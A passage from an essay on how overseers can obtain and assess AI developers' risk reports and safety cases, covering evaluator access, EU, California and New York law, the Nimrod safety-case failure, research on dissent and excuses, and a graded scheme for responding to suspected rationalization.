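Reviewers' terms vary even within one company. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR had much more access and could disclose which findings depended on redacted evidence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises "employee-like access" and wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company they assess. METR still depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose access later if it criticizes redactions, a problem that a reviewer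 with a legal right to the documents would not have.

### What the law provides

The European Commission has the strongest powers to obtain these records. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand the technical documentation the Act requires and any further information it needs to check compliance. It can also evaluate a model itself, with access to source code if necessary. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets, which weakens the argument that handing over records would help competitors.

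California's SB 53, in force since January, relies mainly on required reports. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

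Under a clause in SB 53 that is especially useful to overseers, a developer that redacts a document it must publish has to describe the redaction and keep the full version for five years. The attorney general can use general investigative powers to subpoena such papers, and a subpoena could reach the kind of early memo that would help settle the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, if OpenAI has one.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting. Staff outside this fairly small group have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

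New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, but it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. New York's labor law already gives some protection to employees who report a substantial danger to public safety.

At Anthropic, staff may be the first to notice a misleading redaction. At least 200 employees must receive the full risk report, and the policy lets staff report violations anonymously. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received the full report. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share that widely, which is plausible for a growing company, but fewer people can now compare the full and redacted versions.

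### When a safety case becomes a search for support

An overseer who obtains a developer's full risk assessment may find a long, well-organized argument that the model is safe, which engineers call a safety case. It divides a main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has this form, with eight numbered claims such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". All eight support the conclusion that risk is low, as they should in a safety case, and the chapter lists its limitations separately.

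People who write a safety case may begin with the conclusion. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case was only about two years old. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have caught the danger of fuel leaking near a very hot pipe. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for some 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork.

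BAE Systems, the manufacturer, presented the work as complete when it had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". An independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved it without proper scrutiny. The structured argument, the file of evidence and the outside reviewer did not prevent the accident. An overseer of an AI developer should therefore count the hazards that remain open, and ask what the independent reviewer read and what changed as a result of the review.

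Independent review can work better than that. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small and coarse, and Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. Six months later, METR estimated that this speedup was happening.

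Companies can also assign someone to argue against a release, but the evidence suggests that this helps less than real disagreement. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three to make a business decision. Some groups agreed from the start and others disagreed, and some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from seeking out information that supported their preferred choice.

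A release committee should include people who already doubt that the model is ready, such as testers who have not finished testing it. It should also ask them to write down what would change their minds, so that their dissent is recorded along with a condition that can be tested.

### Do excuses predict rule-breaking at work?

If neutralizations lead employees to break rules, a company could try to train its staff not to use them. Most of the evidence comes from studies of computer security. Siponen and Vance (2010), in *Neutralization*, surveyed 1,449 employees of three organisations in Finland. Each read a scenario in which somebody broke a security policy, said how likely they were to do the same, and rated six kinds of excuse, including denial of injury, the defence of necessity and the metaphor of the ledger. People who accepted the excuses were much more likely to say they would break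 the rule. The threat of formal punishment, colleagues' disapproval and shame no longer predicted their answers once the analysis included neutralization.

The sample is large and the result is clear, but the survey measured the excuse and the intention at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Someone who already shares passwords has reason to agree that sharing them does no harm. The studies of young offenders had the same problem.

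Experiments do better on this point because researchers decide who hears which message. In *Don't make excuses!* (2013), Barlow, Warkentin and colleagues gave employees different security messages, then asked what they would do in a password scenario. Messages that argued against common excuses reduced intentions to break the rule about as much as messages about punishment did. In a later experiment with full-time workers, *Don't Even Think About It!* (2018), they found a strong effect for messages against excuses, a weak one for explanations of why the policy mattered, and none for the message that other employees comply.

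All three studies measured what people said they would do. Sheeran (2002), in *Intention–Behavior Relations*, pooled earlier reviews and found that intentions explained about 28% of the variation in behaviour. Participants in the three studies also imagined a small breach they could commit alone. An executive deciding on a release faces investors, rivals and a committee, and may be able to rewrite the rule.

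Training release committees to recognize these excuses is cheap and probably worth trying, but an overseer shouldn't accept a training certificate in place of decision records. Training might also teach people to avoid the familiar phrases. A company that wants to know whether the training works could train a random half of its product teams and compare how often each half completes its promised tests.

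### Responding to a poor score

An overseer who scores a developer's reason with the six tests has to decide what to do with a bad result. Let p be the probability that the company is rationalizing, F the cost of acting against an honest company, and M the cost of failing to act against a rationalizing one. Acting is worthwhile when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

A request for documents costs an honest company little. If F is 1 and M is 19, the overseer should ask whenever p is above 5%. A public accusation can do lasting damage. If F is 9 and M is 1, the overseer needs more than 90%. The responses should therefore become more severe as the evidence gets stronger:

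| Total score, from even odds | Response |
|---|---|
| Unresolved, or up to +1 | Ask for specific missing records by a set date, and for the company to preserve the rest |
| +2 (80%) | Interview participants separately, and ask the company to correct or complete its public statement |
| +3 (89%) | Arrange an independent review with confidential access, and ask the company to decide again on the full record |
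| +4 or more (94%) | Publish a finding after the company has replied to a draft |

But if only one in five contested decisions involves rationalization, a decision that scores +4 has an 80% chance of involving it, which is too low for a public accusation given the harms assumed here.

Rationalizing is not an offence, but lying to a regulator or omitting a required report may be. An overseer who finds signs of either should refer the case to a regulator or attorney general, even if the score is low. Protective measures also shouldn't wait for a finding about motive. If unfinished tests might reveal a catastrophic flaw, the overseer has grounds to ask for a delay even if the developer is sincere.

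A good first request is narrow. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for seeming to claim a fourfold gain in productivity without making clear what the claim meant or publishing details of the survey behind it. Anthropic could answer that criticism by providing the questionnaire, the number of replies and a definition of the gain, and nobody would have to accuse it of anything to ask for them.

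False accusations also affect what companies write down. The most damaging sentence about Anthropic's August report came from a private document that the company chose to share. If overseers treat every private doubt as proof of deceit, staff will stop recording doubts, and the next evaluator will find none in the files. On the public evidence, the August report warrants the mildest response in the table, a request for the drafts, the forecasts and the history of the July revision.
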